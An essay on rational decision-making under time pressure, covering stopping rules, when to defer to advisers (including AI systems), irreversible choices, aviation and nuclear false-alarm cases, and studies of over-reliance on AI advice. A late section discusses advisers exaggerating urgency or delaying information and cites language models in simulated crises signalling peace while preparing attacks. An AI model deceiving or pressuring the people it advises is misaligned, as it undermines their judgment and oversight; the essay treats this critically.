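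Ahmed and Salow add a stranger case, in which you do better not to look at a clock. The clock has 60 positions and no markings, and at a glance you can tell where its hand points only to within one position either way. Two bets cost 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the position is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. If the hand points to 53, a glance tells you only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. The same thing happens at every position, whereas without looking you would buy neither bet. This assumes you treat the three positions as equally likely. If a glance makes the middle one seem much more likely than its neighbours, as it may well do, looking helps.

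A person in a hurry rarely meets the conditions about the harm of delay and about open options. Every minute she spends looking sets her back in some way, and some of her options may disappear while she looks.

### The value of thinking

Good's theorem concerns evidence from outside, such as a tip or a test result. The standard theory does not account for learning by thinking, because it assumes that people already know everything that follows from what they know. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who has to bet on a distant digit of π would therefore need to calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

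*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) treats an unfinished calculation as a kind of uncertainty. In its example, you choose between $100 and a sum that depends on a 500-digit number. You get nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. You can see the number, so in one sense you already know the sum, but until you test whether the number is prime, you can only give a probability.

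Suppose the probability is 50%. The gamble is then worth $100 on average, the same as the safe payment. If you test the number first, you will take $200 half the time and $100 the other half, which averages $150, or $50 more than you would get without testing. The test is therefore worth doing if it takes $20 worth of your time, but if it takes $60 worth, you are better off taking the $100 without testing.

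The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from one more step of thinking, minus the cost of that step. In this example it is $30 if the work costs $20, and −$10 if it costs $60. Good suggested in 1971 that a rational person should count the cost of deliberation when she maximises expected utility. Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a theory for computer programs in the late 1980s. Horvitz was interested in programs that support medical decisions, and *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) concentrates on real-time decisions, when someone has to act before the program can finish its analysis. In *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989), he and his colleagues defined the value of a computation by how it is likely to change the program's probabilities. The resulting rule, as *Learning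 to select computations* (2017) states it, is to stop thinking when no computation has positive value and then take the action that looks best.

Thinking that gets cut short is more useful if it has already produced an answer. An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever it has to stop, and that answer tends to improve the longer it runs. For example, you can approximate the square root of 7 by starting with the range from 2 to 3 and repeatedly halving it. The square of 2.5 is 6.25, which is too small, so the root lies between 2.5 and 3. The square of 2.75 is about 7.56, which is too large, so the root lies between 2.5 and 2.75. Many chess programs similarly search one move ahead, then two, then three, and can play the best move found so far if time runs out.

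This kind of progress doesn't help with every question. If you have to bet on the hundredth decimal place of the square root of 7, you need more than 300 halvings to work it out, and you still have to guess if you stop after 200.

### When to stop collecting evidence

Suppose you have to choose between two answers that are equally likely to be right. You can collect signals, such as test results or separate attempts at an estimate. Each signal independently points to the right answer 70% of the time. You lose 2 units for each signal you collect and 100 for a wrong final answer.

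By Bayes' rule, each signal multiplies the odds on the answer it supports by 70 ÷ 30, and a signal for the other answer cancels it, so only the lead matters. If one answer is two signals ahead, its odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 84.5%, whether you have collected two signals or twenty. The best rule is to stop as soon as either answer leads by a fixed number of signals, k. Abraham Wald developed tests of this kind in the 1940s.

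Each signal moves the lead towards the right answer by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If k is 3, you finish three ahead on the right answer 92.7% of the time and three ahead on the wrong answer 7.3% of the time, so the average final lead for the right answer is 2.56. Getting there takes 2.56 ÷ 0.4 = 6.4 signals on average. The table gives the results for other values of k, with the total cost of signals and errors.

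| Lead at which you stop (k) | Chance of being right | Average number of signals | Total cost if a signal costs 2 | Total cost if a signal costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess at once) | 50% | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 32.0 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 22.4 | 32.8 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 20.1 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 22.0 | 50.0 |

The best stopping point is a lead of three if a signal costs 2, and a lead of two if it costs 5, even though stopping at two makes you wrong about twice as often. If a signal costs between 6 and 20, it is best to take one and follow it, and above 20 it is best to guess. When a signal costs 5, waiting for a lead of four is no better than guessing, because the signals cost as much as the errors they prevent.

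Stopping at a lead also takes far fewer signals than fixing the number in advance. Someone who stops at a lead of three uses 6.4 signals on average, because she doesn't keep collecting them once the answer is fairly clear. If she fixed the number in advance, she would need 13 to be right as often.

The calculation assumes that each signal is new, so you can't build up a lead by reading the same notes three times. Another person's opinion could also count as a signal, with its own accuracy, if it isn't based on the same notes.

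Valuing one signal at a time can make you stop too early. Suppose you have a lead of one. The next signal will either increase the lead to two or bring you back to a tie, and neither result gives you a reason to switch answers. That signal alone is therefore worth nothing, and waiting for it loses you 2 units. But continuing until you have a lead of three cuts your chance of being wrong from 30% to 7.3%. That improvement is worth 22.7 units, and waiting for the further signals loses you only about 10.8. This is why Russell and Wefald's full definition of the value of a step of thinking includes the best use of the steps that could follow it.

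However, working out the best use of all later steps is usually impractical. *Selecting Computations* (2012) describes the general problem of choosing which computations to run and stopping when further computation isn't worth the time it takes, and tests approximate methods on the board game Go. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), programs that look only one step ahead when choosing what to compute still plan better than programs that choose without estimating the value of their computations.

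### Deciding how long to decide

To use the table, you have to know how accurate the signals are and how much time and effort they take to get, then do the arithmetic, which also takes time. You could first ask whether the arithmetic is worth doing, but answering that takes time too, and so on without end. Lipman describes the problem this creates for economists. They explain imperfect choices by supposing that people pick the best method of choosing, given the time and effort each method takes. But if people choose actions imperfectly because choosing well is hard, they presumably choose methods imperfectly for the same reason.

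Lipman's own solution starts with the set of possible actions. He adds every way the person could find out which action is best, then every way she could find out which of those ways is best, and so on. He proves that this process eventually reaches a fixed point, a set that further rounds leave unchanged, though it may take infinitely many rounds. This set contains everything the person could do, including all the ways she could think further. Lipman assumes that she takes whichever option looks best to her.

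The economist constructs the infinite sequence to describe her situation, so she doesn't have to go through it herself. The proof shows that an economist can consistently describe someone with limited reasoning ability as choosing her best option as she sees it. But she can't use the proof to decide how long to think, since her view of the options may be badly mistaken.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better on average in the same environment. They contrast this with a program that always finds the right chess move but takes 10^50 times too long. A bounded-optimal program doesn't have to justify each decision about how long to think. It can use a fixed time limit without checking whether the limit is a good one, if checking would take more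 time than it saved.

The designer still has to find the program, which can be very hard. Russell and Subramanian show how to do it for a simple class of machines and illustrate the method with an automated mail-sorting facility. But the designer does this work only once, in advance, and the program can then use the result thousands of times. People can also make rules in advance. A hospital can decide how many tests to run on a patient with chest pain before one arrives, so that staff don't have to work it out under time pressure. How well the rule works depends on how closely the patient resembles those it was written for.

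A program can also learn from practice when to stop thinking. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) is the later version of the paper that states the stopping rule. It describes an algorithm that searches for a good policy, since finding the perfect one would take far too much computing. The algorithm uses two limits on the value of further information, which is at least the value of a single step and at most the value of knowing everything. If you have a lead of one in the example with signals, these limits are 0 and 30 units before costs, and the actual value of continuing to a lead of three is 22.7. A learned policy has the same weakness as a fixed rule, because it may fail on a problem unlike those the program practised on.

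Lin observes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that people stop the regress somewhere in daily life, and philosophers have tried to explain why stopping is rational. Part of the explanation may be that less is usually at stake at each successive level. In the example, choosing a good answer over a wrong one saves 100 units, while choosing a lead of three over two or four saves only about 2, the amount one signal uses. Using more than 2 units to choose the lead would therefore be a waste, and deciding whether to choose it carefully should use even less.

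This works only if you already have a rough idea of the costs. If you don't know whether a signal costs 2 units or 20, the choice of stopping rule matters a great deal. When signals cost 20 units each, stopping at a lead of three costs about 135 units in total, compared with 50 for guessing.

Even a good rule for when to stop deliberating will sometimes lead you to a worse action than more thought would have. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* calls this the problem of rational irrationality, because it can seem rational to deliberate in a way that leads you to act irrationally. One response is to judge an action by the deliberation that produced it. This would mean that someone who stops deliberating once one option is far enough ahead has acted rationally, even if they get the wrong answer. This standard is fairer to people who have to decide quickly, since more time would nearly always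 have improved some of their decisions.

### When a simple rule beats a fuller analysis

Simple rules save time, but the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that they also often lead to better decisions than procedures that are optimal in theory, according to Wikipedia's *Bounded rationality*. One of his rules, take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable clue that distinguishes them and ignores all the others. For instance, to guess which of two cities is larger, you might ask only whether one of them has a football team in the top division.

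Ignoring information can help because a fuller analysis has more quantities to estimate, and estimates from a few cases are often far off. Suppose a chain of shops wants to predict average daily sales at a new branch. Sales at each shop vary from day to day by about 20 units, and the shops' long-run averages typically differ from the chain's average by 5 units. A manager could use the average of the new branch's first few days, or ignore those days and use the chain's average. The table shows the typical error of each prediction, with the best combination of the two averages in the last column.

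| Days of sales at the new branch | Error using the branch's own average | Error using the chain's average | Error using the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 1.9 |

After four days, the manager who ignores the branch's own sales has half the error of the one who relies on them entirely. She loses this advantage by day 16.

Defenders of standard decision theory can reply that the rule has only outperformed a bad analysis. The best combination of the two averages gives the branch's average a weight of 20% after four days and more as the days accumulate, and it is more accurate at every stage than either average alone. This fits Good's theorem, since free data can't be expected to harm someone who updates on them correctly.

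The reply is correct, but after four days the best combination has a typical error only half a unit smaller than the chain's average does, which may not be worth the effort. To find that combination, the manager also has to know how much shops usually differ. If she thinks they typically differ by 20 when they actually differ by 5, she will give the first four days a weight of 80%, and her typical error will be about 8, compared with 5 if she had ignored them. She can't detect this mistake from four days of sales at one branch.

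## How urgency changes the case for deferring

Following someone else's answer becomes more attractive when taking time to think leads to greater losses. The example where each signal is right 70% of the time shows how much. If a wrong choice adds 100 units to your loss and you use the best stopping rule, your average total loss is 20.1 units when each signal adds 2, and 32.8 when each adds 5.

You can also ask an adviser that answers instantly and for free, but you don't know how reliable it is. It is equally likely to be right 95% or 60% of the time, so its answer has a 77.5% chance of being right, and following it loses you 22.5 units on average. If each signal loses you 2 units, you do better working out the answer yourself. Following the adviser becomes the better choice at about 2.4 units per signal, so you should follow it if each signal loses you 5.

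The adviser is no more accurate when signals cost 5. Urgency has only made your alternative worse.

You can also treat the adviser's answer as a first piece of evidence and then collect signals, assuming the adviser's errors are independent of the signals' errors. If each signal adds 2 to the loss, the best rule is to stop when the signals for the adviser's answer outnumber those against it by two, or when those against outnumber those for it by four. This rule lowers the average loss to 16.6. If each signal adds 5, none are worth collecting, and the best choice is to follow the adviser's answer immediately.

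Both calculations assume that the worst the adviser can do is give the wrong one of two answers. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that its recommendation contains a mistake you would have caught by thinking it through, such as a dose in the wrong units, and that following it would then cause a further loss of 1,000. This adds 20 to the average loss from deferring.

| | Average loss if a signal costs 2 | Average loss if a signal costs 5 |
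|---|---|---|
| Deliberate without the adviser | 20.1 | 32.8 |
| Follow the adviser | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Follow the adviser, with a 2% risk of losing 1,000 more | 42.5 | 42.5 |

Deliberating is now better than following the adviser at both levels of urgency. If urgency raised the loss from gathering each signal above 12.5 units, you should follow even this adviser. The best you could do by deliberating would then be to rely on one signal, which would lose you more than the 42.5 units you would lose by following the adviser. But if the risk of disaster were 3% instead of 2%, no amount of urgency could justify following the adviser, because doing so would lose you 52.5 units and guessing would lose you only 50.

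Urgency therefore favours deferring to an adviser only if the probability of its worst errors, multiplied by the harm they would do, is less than what you would lose by acting without its advice. A good average record doesn't establish this. An adviser that causes a disaster in 2% of cases has a 13% chance of getting through 100 cases without one. You would need about 149 cases in a row without a disaster to be 95% sure that the rate was below 2%.

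In the physician's case, the harm from wrongly following the system depends on which drug it recommends. With the harms assumed earlier, 20 units for wrongly giving steroids and 100 for wrongly giving the clot-dissolving drug, giving steroids was justified if the system had more than a one in six chance of being right. If it had recommended the clot-dissolving drug, the physician would have needed that chance to be more than five in six.

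### When a choice is irreversible

Some actions remove the chance to use what you learn later. Suppose a town can drain a marsh for farmland. Draining has a 60% chance of gaining the town 100 units and a 40% chance of losing it 100, because the marsh may be protecting the town from floods. Draining now is therefore worth 60 − 40 = 20 units on average. A survey will show within a year whether draining is safe, but a year's delay loses 10 units of farm income. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units on average, because the town will then drain the marsh only if the survey shows that it is safe.

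A council that compared only the gains and losses of draining would go ahead, because 20 is more than zero. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that this comparison leaves out what is now called quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and there is an opportunity to learn more.

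Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related measure for business investments. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is what learning is worth if you preserve the marsh, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of preserving it. In the example, waiting without a survey would be worth 20 − 10 = 10. The survey adds 40, which is the quasi-option value. Waiting for the survey is worth 30 more than draining now, which is the value on Dixit and Pindyck's measure.

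Irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting. The town should drain the marsh at once if a year's delay would lose it more than 40 units. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one time to another.

Waiting can also be irreversible. If the offer to buy the farmland expires tonight, the council gives up the sale by waiting for the survey. The physician can't keep her options open by doing nothing, because the patient may die in the meantime. She should ask which action leaves the most useful choices for the next hour. She can give steroids and still give the clot-dissolving drug if a scan then shows a new clot, but she can't take that drug back if the patient bleeds into the sac around his heart. The harms of 20 and 100 may already reflect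 this difference, in which case she shouldn't count it again.

An adviser can therefore be right about the facts and wrong about what to do. A system that estimates a 60% chance that the marsh is safe to drain may be perfectly calibrated, but the council still shouldn't drain it this year. Before following a recommendation to do something irreversible, you need to know whether the adviser has compared acting now with waiting, not just with never acting.

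### Options between obeying and deliberating

A decision-maker in a hurry can often take a reversible first step. The council could drain one field and watch the water level. The physician could give one dose of steroids while a colleague prepares the scan.

She can also check only the premise that would change her choice. At a 20% chance of an inflamed heart, giving steroids does 16 units of harm on average. The bedside ultrasound described earlier has a 20% chance of showing fluid, which would raise the probability of an inflamed heart to 60%. She would then give steroids, with an expected harm of 8. If the ultrasound showed no fluid, the probability would fall to 10%, and she would give the clot-dissolving drug, with an expected harm of 10. The expected harm with the ultrasound is therefore 9.6, so it is worth doing if the delay does less than 6.4 units of harm.

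If the physician already thinks the chance of an inflamed heart is above about 31%, the ultrasound is worth nothing, because she would give steroids whatever it showed. This makes it hard to combine deference with checking. If she adopts the system's estimate of 90%, she will rightly conclude, given that estimate, that she has no reason to do the ultrasound. She should therefore decide what to check before she decides how far to trust the system.

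Checks for disastrous mistakes are the exception. Take the adviser with a 2% risk of causing a loss of 1,000, when each signal adds 5 to the loss. Suppose a quick check of the dose also adds 5 and catches nine out of ten of these mistakes. The average loss from following the adviser then falls from 42.5 to about 30, which is lower than the average loss from deliberating alone. The check gives almost no evidence about whether the diagnosis is right, but it limits the damage if the adviser is badly wrong.

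A second adviser can help in the same way if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it is also right 77.5% of the time, its errors are independent of the first adviser's, and neither can cause a disaster. They agree in about 65% of cases and are then right 92% of the time. If each signal adds 5 units to your loss, following the advisers when they agree and deliberating when they disagree loses about 16.5 units on average, compared with 22.5 for following one adviser.

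### Rules agreed before the emergency

People can do some of this thinking in advance. If you knew whether your adviser was right 95% or 60% of the time, you would follow it in the first case and ignore it in the second. Knowing this would save you at least 3.6 units per decision when signals cost 5. A hospital can't find this out during an emergency, but it can test its software beforehand and base a rule on the result.

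Aviation shows what can happen when people don't share a rule. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is imminent. It follows fixed calculations and isn't an AI system in the modern sense. At high altitude, it gives the order about 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest.

The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes a collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. An air traffic controller, working alone between two screens, told a Russian passenger jet to descend. Seven seconds later, the jet's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an order to climb, while the TCAS on a cargo plane issued an order to descend, which its pilots obeyed. The Russian jet's copilot pointed out the order to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft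 collided 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, killing all 71 people on both aircraft.

Investigators concluded that both crews had followed the procedures their airlines had trained them in. The Russian jet's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. DW, a German broadcaster, reported that European officials thought international rules required pilots to follow TCAS, while Russian officials expected pilots to consider both TCAS and the controller's instructions before deciding for themselves.

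The two positions resemble the pre-emption view and the total evidence view. Good's theorem supports weighing both instructions only when doing so takes no time or other resources, and a pilot with 35 seconds has no time to spare. He also needs the other pilot to know what he will do, because the two systems choose opposite manoeuvres and each crew has to carry out its own. Since TCAS gives an order only when ordinary separation has failed, a conflicting instruction from the controller is weak evidence that the order is wrong.

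*ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002) describes seven incidents from before the collision. An inadequate response to the system reduced safety in five, and an accurate response greatly improved it in the other two. These are selected cases, so they don't give the system's error rate, but they support the same rule. The German investigators asked the UN's aviation body to give TCAS priority over controllers, and MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that the UN body did so in November 2003.

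A rule of this kind suits TCAS because its domain is narrow and obeying it usually does little harm. One manual put the typical change in altitude at 300 to 500 feet. A language model can recommend almost anything, so a rule to follow it in every emergency would put no such limit on the harm. A hospital could instead require staff to act immediately on the model's advice to stop a drug, but to get a second opinion before following its advice to give a dangerous one.

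Anyone who writes such a rule should also test the adviser under deadlines, because it may behave differently. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, the scenarios with and without deadlines also differed in other ways, and winning a simulated crisis isn't the same as giving accurate advice. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that results from unhurried tests will predict how an adviser performs in an emergency.

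### When the adviser says there is no time

In the example with signals, an adviser could get you to stop deliberating and follow it just by convincing you that signals cost 5 instead of 2, without giving any evidence for its answer. An adviser that wants you to follow it therefore has a motive to exaggerate the urgency, and a claim of urgency needs evidence like any other claim.

Suppose one case in ten is urgent. The adviser claims urgency in 95% of the urgent cases and 40% of the others, so its claim has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 and raises the probability of urgency from 10% to 21%. A hospital can estimate these rates by recording how often patients marked as urgent turn out to be urgent.

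A probability of 21% may still be enough to justify hurrying if delay could kill someone. A manipulative adviser can exploit this by claiming that delay would do as much harm as it likes. One protection is to check the urgency separately, which is often easier than checking the main argument. The physician can't verify that lupus has inflamed the heart, but she can see whether the patient's blood pressure is falling. She can also ask what exactly will happen in ten minutes, and how she could tell if that claim were false. This check may be harder for an AI company whose system warns that a rival is about to overtake it, because the company's lead depends on progress that the rival keeps secret.

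The adviser can also create urgency by reporting information late. If a system receives notice of a noon deadline in the morning but doesn't report it until 11:50, the deadline is real but the shortage of time was avoidable. People should then ask why they weren't told earlier. The cause may be a badly designed alert rather than malice, but models can misstate their intentions when it helps them win. In some of Payne's games, they signalled peace while preparing to attack.

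Sometimes a decision is urgent only if the claim that needs checking is true. In the early hours of 9 November 1979, American computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. In Robert Gates's account, quoted by the National Security Archive, the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sat alone, expecting everyone to be dead in half an hour. He had so little time only if the attack was real, and in fact someone had loaded a training tape into the warning computer by mistake. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that the Americans discovered the mistake when they looked at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. This check was already part of the standard procedure, so nobody had to think of it or argue for it under pressure.

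### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Four years later, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov faced a similar alarm. He was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where he had to assess warnings from a satellite system that had entered service that year. Ground radar gave Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites were meant to extend this to 30. Shortly after midnight, the system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more.

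In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov recalls that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second he delayed left the country's leaders less time. Operators watching for missiles by other means told him they had seen nothing, but the protocol required him to rely on the computer. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, and 23 minutes later he realised that no missiles had arrived.

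Forden and colleagues think that sunlight reflecting off high clouds set off the alarm. They report that Petrov decided nobody would start a war with just five missiles. This was a "broken leg" of the kind Meehl described.

Bayes' rule supports his doubt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, that the new system gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and that it never missed a real attack. After an alarm, the odds of an attack would be 1 to 100. If a report of only five missiles was ten times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, the odds would fall to 1 to 1,000. The other operators' silence may have added little evidence, because if they relied on ground radar, they would also have seen nothing in the first minutes of a real attack.

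Petrov put the odds at 50-50. Even at those odds, the earlier analysis supports what he did. Confirming a false alarm could have contributed to a nuclear war. Dismissing a real one would have used up valuable minutes, but the Soviet Union had built its forces to survive a first strike and then retaliate. At worst, trusting the system would therefore have added much more harm than waiting, since an attack already under way would have been terrible whatever he reported.

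Waiting would also bring new evidence, since real missiles would soon appear on radar. But Petrov's report could have done irreversible harm too, because if the missiles were real, his superiors might have lost the chance to prepare. As a middle course, he could have passed on the alarm with his reasons for doubting it. Nobody knows whether this would have been safer, because it depends on how commanders would have reacted when frightened.

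The following year, as Forden and colleagues describe, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a very different angle, so sunlight could not blind both at once. This is a practical example of a second independent adviser. A second satellite in the same position would have detected the same reflections and confirmed the false alarm.

The case doesn't show that Petrov saved the world. Any of the several levels of command above him might have recognised the error, and Soviet leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. Forden and colleagues describe the arrangements for authorising a launch at that time as unclear.

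It also does not show that people should overrule machines in emergencies. The commander over Überlingen set aside an automated warning too, and 71 people died. Obeying a false warning there would have changed the plane's altitude by a few hundred feet, while in the other case it could have started a nuclear war. An observer could have known this difference beforehand, without knowing which warning was true.

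One success is also weak evidence that Petrov could tell real attacks from false alarms, because an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have made the same correct decision that night. To find out whether its officers could tell the difference, the Soviet Union would have had to test them on realistic drills that simulated both attacks and malfunctions.

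## What people do with AI advice when time is short

To test how people use advice from an AI system, researchers choose problems whose answers they know, make sure the system gets some of them wrong, and count how often participants follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. In some experiments, participants also face a deadline or stand to lose money.

Experimenters often look for automation bias, which the FDA describes as over-relying on automated suggestions. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, define it more narrowly, as treating automated cues as infallible and following them instead of looking for more information. They distinguish errors of commission, in which people adopt a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the system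 didn't flag.

On this definition, over-reliance alone doesn't prove automation bias, because someone can sensibly follow a system that she knows is sometimes wrong.

### Puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), 316 people recruited online prescribed medicine to fictional sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, which the player used to work out which of five medicines to prescribe. The best medicine scored 1, one that worked but addressed fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so a player who always followed it would have scored 0.70 on average.

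Everyone played for 20 minutes. Some players saw a timer that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle, though they could keep working after it reached zero. Some got no advice, some saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and some had to answer before seeing the recommendation and could then change their answer. The table gives the results without the timer, then with it. Over-reliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that players gave as their own answer.

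| Help | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice at once | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Answer first, then advice | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

For players who saw the advice at once, the timer raised over-reliance from 41% to 59%. Following the system more often was partly sensible, because players without advice did much worse when hurried, as in the earlier example with signals, while the system was as accurate as before. Hurried players with advice scored only slightly less than unhurried ones, and still a little more than the system would have scored alone.

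The timer also changed which kind of help was better. Without it, players took about as long whether or not they answered before seeing the advice. With it, answering first took 14 seconds longer and raised the average score by only 0.02, which could be chance. At these speeds, a player who sees the advice at once scores about 22 points in 20 minutes, while one who answers first scores about 17. A doctor with a queue of patients might reasonably care about the total, but a doctor with one patient should care about the score per case, which was about the same for both methods.

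In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had each of 159 people play five-minute shifts both with and without a timer. Over-reliance on advice that appeared immediately was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be chance. But people who had played with the timer kept hurrying after it was gone, so the comparison probably understates the timer's effect. If doctors do the same, habits they form on busy nights could affect how they use an AI system on quiet ones.

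### Who over-relies

Some players over-relied on the AI much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split the players in half by how often they followed bad advice. A player's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, and players who over-relied more also tended to answer faster.

Under time pressure, players in both the more and less over-reliant halves scored higher than players without advice, but only the less over-reliant half also beat the system's own score. Part of this difference is automatic, because copying wrong answers lowers a player's score. But most of it remained when the researchers sorted players by their over-reliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

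On hard puzzles with the timer, having to answer before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy from 55% to 70% among players who over-relied on it more heavily. The other players were about as accurate either way, and faster when they saw the advice at once. These figures need confirmation because they come from an exploratory analysis of a group who received a random mix of the three kinds of help. If they hold up, a hospital could delay the system's advice only for staff who have a record of copying its mistakes. The hospital would need to use those records because none of the personality traits measured reliably predicted who would over-rely.

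### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to do a task from their jobs, estimating what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, participants saw the same images with an AI system's estimates. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made serious errors on the rest. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

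The AI's estimates reduced the typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But some genetic tests are reliable only if at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells, so for treatment it matters most that the estimate is on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, participants moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the system. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

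Participants wrongly followed the system across the line in 38 cases, about 7% of all the estimates, and the rate was the same with and without the countdown. Hurry may still have made these errors worse. They averaged 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference could be chance. Better evidence comes from all the estimates together, where participants moved 49% of the way from their first answer towards the system's without the countdown and 55% of the way with it. A hospital that counted only how often bad advice changed a diagnosis would miss this kind of effect.

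The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the system was right, while the 59% in the puzzle experiment is a share only of the cases where the advice was bad. The difference therefore doesn't show that pathologists are much harder to mislead than puzzle players. Some participants may also have changed their estimates just because two weeks had passed.

### Drone operators with four seconds

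In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at a Belgian military academy to act as drone operators. In each trial they had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, sometimes with an AI system's recommendation. They attacked in 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified and in 2% of those where it clearly wasn't. In morally difficult trials, where an attack could harm civilians and holding back could endanger allied troops, they attacked 60% of the time.

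The researchers expected that hurried participants would rely more on the AI and that this would change their decisions. They report no effect from the AI or the deadline on how often participants attacked. But participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and at 71 with four seconds to decide and 73 with fifteen.

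This result doesn't show that the participants resisted bad advice, because the paper doesn't give the system's accuracy or compare responses to right and wrong recommendations. If the system recommended attacking in some of the difficult trials and holding back in others, participants could have followed it every time without changing the overall rate of attacks.

Salatino and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In one, people who assigned unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of an automated adviser's mistakes when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. In the other, people screened X-rays of luggage in 4.5 or 9 seconds. The shorter limit made them less accurate with or without an automated aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. But Rosbach and colleagues cite the luggage study as evidence that people rely less on a system when time is short.

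The order in which people see the answers may explain some of this conflict. People tend to start from the first answer they see and adjust it, a habit called anchoring, and they may stop adjusting sooner when hurried. Hurry should therefore increase agreement with the AI when its answer comes first, but may lead people to keep their own answer when they form it first. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had less time to revise their first answer usually relied less on the AI. The physician had concluded that a blood thinner had failed before she saw the system's diagnosis, so hurry could make her too reluctant to defer.

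### Making people answer first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an experiment in which 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.

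Buçinca and colleagues compared showing people an AI's suggestions at once with three designs that made them answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestions. They call these designs cognitive forcing functions because the designs are meant to make people think at the moment of decision. As a group, the three designs reduced over-reliance on the AI but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

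These participants weren't under time pressure. A 30-second wait would take 5% of the physician's ten minutes, which she can probably spare, but nearly all of the 35 seconds a pilot has after a collision warning. Answering first would take the physician no extra time, since she already has a diagnosis. But Swaroop and colleagues warn that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after working out their own answer, so a hospital that introduces the rule should also measure under-reliance.

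### Why an explanation can make people agree with a wrong answer

Designers hoped explanations would help people notice when an AI system was wrong, but checking an explanation for flaws takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues think people instead form a general impression of the system's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. In the physician's case, the thirty steps could raise her trust in the system even if she read none of them.

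Suppose a person accepts 80% of a system's right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones, and explanations raise these figures to 90% and 60%. Her acceptance becomes weaker evidence that the system is right, because the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. Whether the explanations improve her decisions depends on how often the system is right. In the table, each question has two possible answers.

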